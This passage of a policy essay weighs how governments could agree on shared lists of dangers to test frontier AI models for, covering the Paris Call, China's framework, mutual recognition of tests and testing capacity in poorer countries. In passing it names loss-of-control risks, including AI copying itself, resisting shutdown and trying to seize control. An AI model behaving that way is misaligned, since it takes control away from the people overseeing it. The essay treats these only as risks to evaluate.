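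- In the EU, it is already a capability that developers must consider. The AI Office covered it in a review of technological developments in November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Office could issue guidance fairly soon, but would have to get the Code revised to make it one of the compulsory risks.
- In California, a legislator could introduce a bill without waiting for the Department of Technology, whose annual advice doesn't have to cover the subject.

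Getting evidence is a bigger obstacle than procedure. The companies hold the best evidence of acceleration, and Anthropic redacted much of it from METR's October assessment. If legislators insist on public proof before they add the entry, a developer can block it by keeping its records secret. Legislators could instead first require developers to measure the acceleration and report it confidentially, which would take much less proof to justify than a limit on research. After a year, they would have a better basis for setting the level that triggers more tests.

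Developers could fairly object that faster research also produces better medicines and safer models, and that a company should not face extra scrutiny just because its programmers use AI well. The trigger should therefore depend on how quickly dangerous capabilities are improving. A company that used AI to make its models cheaper to run, but not better at hacking or biology, would keep its old timetable.

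### What governments have agreed on

A national list doesn't bind developers in other countries. In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Support later grew to nearly 30 countries. The statement calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access, and common standards. It also calls on UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds", but it doesn't specify which capabilities or who would set the thresholds.

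According to Enikos' *AI*, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer an AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN system. Nuclear inspectors know which materials they have to account for, but the members of an AI agency would first need to agree on what it should look for.

France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain came closer to a list in November, when they signed the Paris Call. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a particular focus on cyber misuse; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; and risks from autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. Ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their support makes testers more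 likely to get access, but it also means that companies under test helped adopt the list.

The signatories' influence is limited. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

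Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework would be very hard to create before the United States had a domestic one. Canada's UN ambassador, David Lametti, was more hopeful and suggested that mid-sized countries could combine their economic weight with California's to persuade the largest companies. This might work on companies that want customers in those places. It would have less effect on models that a company uses only internally or that anyone can download.

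### What China lists

Chinese official documents cover nearly the same three catastrophes as the Paris Call. In September 2024, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could find and exploit software flaws automatically. It also describes a future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. The committee issued a second version a year later, so it can revise its list faster than most legislatures could.

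The framework also includes discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order, so in that respect it is closer to the EU's long list of examples than to SB 53. But the framework is guidance. Before offering a chatbot to the public, Chinese companies have to check for a rather different set of 31 risks, listed in security requirements that the same committee published in 2024. These risks mainly concern what a model writes, and they include incitement to overthrow the state, harm to the country's image, discrimination and violations of privacy.

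No democratic government could accept the first two as shared tests, and China would be very unlikely to accept CAISI's test of whether models repeat Beijing's narratives. The United States and China could leave such entries out of a common list and still agree to test whether models help people make a nerve agent.

Agreeing on the list's headings would not give foreign testers access to Chinese laboratories, or Chinese testers access to American ones. Testing whether a model can help make weapons can reveal what a government knows about making them. It would be more realistic to start with each country testing its own models and exchanging methods for less sensitive tests, such as whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown.

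### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. If six countries each test for the same three dangers, a developer has to host 18 evaluations of every major model. With full mutual recognition, it would host three, and each tester could have much more time.

The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. They also want the international network of government AI institutes to make methods and results more comparable. Comparable results would let German officials see how a British test differed from their own, but would not oblige them to accept it. Britain and Germany have separately agreed to share good practice in evaluation, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce.

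The United States and the EU recognise each other's inspections of drug factories but decide for themselves which drugs to approve. AI regulators could similarly accept another country's test results without adopting its decision about how to respond. If AISI found that a model could break into a hardened network, for instance, Canada could rely on that finding and still set its own threshold for delaying a release.

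Mutual recognition would need to let countries stop accepting each other's test results. SB 53's rules on incident reporting have a similar provision. California may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter, but must withdraw that permission if the federal rule no longer meets that standard. Without such a provision, developers would take their models to whichever country tested least carefully, and every other country would have to accept the result. Countries should also repeat a random sample of each other's tests, because a mistake by one institute would affect every country that relies on its results.

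Countries would also need a common vocabulary. In its analysis of the 2024 Seoul summit, the Atlantic Council noted that countries had not agreed on the difference between a "frontier" model and an "advanced" one, or on what counts as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed that a new organisation of AI developers and third-party evaluators coordinate evaluations and produce standards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that evaluators working with the leading companies were focusing only on extreme risks and neglecting others, such as harm to economies or political systems. The consortium might have broadened the testing, but it would also have given developers a formal role in coordinating tests of their own models. A network of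 government institutes has a better claim to authority because voters can remove the governments behind it, though only in member countries with free elections.

### Who has the capacity to test

All six governments that first signed the Paris Call are from high-income countries. Sierra Leone's leader took part in the meeting, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), but the country was not among the signatories. The September statement had a broader group of signatories, with Kenya and South Africa among the first. It called for countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation", which could mean being able to run their own tests or only to read the results of someone else's.

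Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten members in the government network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models, while Kenya, the only African member, had moved only from labelling data to designing tasks. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran evaluations that others had designed. So even a rich member can take part without deciding what to test.

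Adan and colleagues also studied 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. More money would help, because only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power, according to a UN estimate the researchers cite. But if a foreign company provides free computing credits, it can also withdraw them. The researchers call this a "control gap", which persists even when the shortage of equipment is temporarily solved.

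Access to the best models also depends on the US government. In June 2026, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and days later G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. A US decision could cut off even a well-funded institute in Nairobi or Paris from a model it was testing.

A few rich states can produce a competent list, and may even choose dangers that threaten every country, such as an engineered pandemic. But they would still need the right to choose for the other countries. A poorer government's consent is weak evidence of that right if, as Buchanan and Keohane warned, that government can't realistically refuse.

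### A short shared list with national additions

One proposal is that countries share only a few entries and each add its own. Suppose 30 countries must all approve every shared entry, and each has an independent 99% chance of approving each one. The chance that all 30 approve three entries is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. For ten entries, it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Real governments bargain and copy each other, so these percentages are not reliable estimates, but each added entry does give every country another opportunity to veto.

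If the shared list were short, the EU could add discrimination to its own list and Kenya could add fraud in Kiswahili without other countries' agreement. China could keep its tests for political content, and other countries would have no duty to run them or recognise the results. Each government would have to explain its additions to its own public.

The usual objection to additions, that they create a patchwork, is a good argument for a common definition of who must be tested but a weaker one against different lists. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that American states already define covered developers differently, and that five or ten more definitions would make compliance even harder. A company can plan for an extra test more easily than for uncertainty about whether a law applies to it at all. Countries could reduce the burden of extra tests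 by using the same methods for any additions they share.

A more serious problem is that some countries have much more power to enforce their additions. The EU can make a company test for discrimination because the company wants European customers, and CSET suggests that the EU's Code may shape expectations around the world. If Sierra Leone demanded an extra test, the company might stop offering its model there. The shared list would then get the money and the best testers, while tests for poorer countries' concerns would remain optional and those countries would have to pay for them.

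Regional groups could help by adopting additions together, since a company would find it harder to abandon all of West Africa than one country. The governments that want the shared list could also pay for some additions. They might set aside part of the network's budget for tests chosen by members that can't afford to run their own, and guarantee those members computing power and model access for several years. Kenya's institute could then test for fraud because Kenya considered it important, publish the result, and repeat the test on the next model without asking Britain or Singapore to run it.
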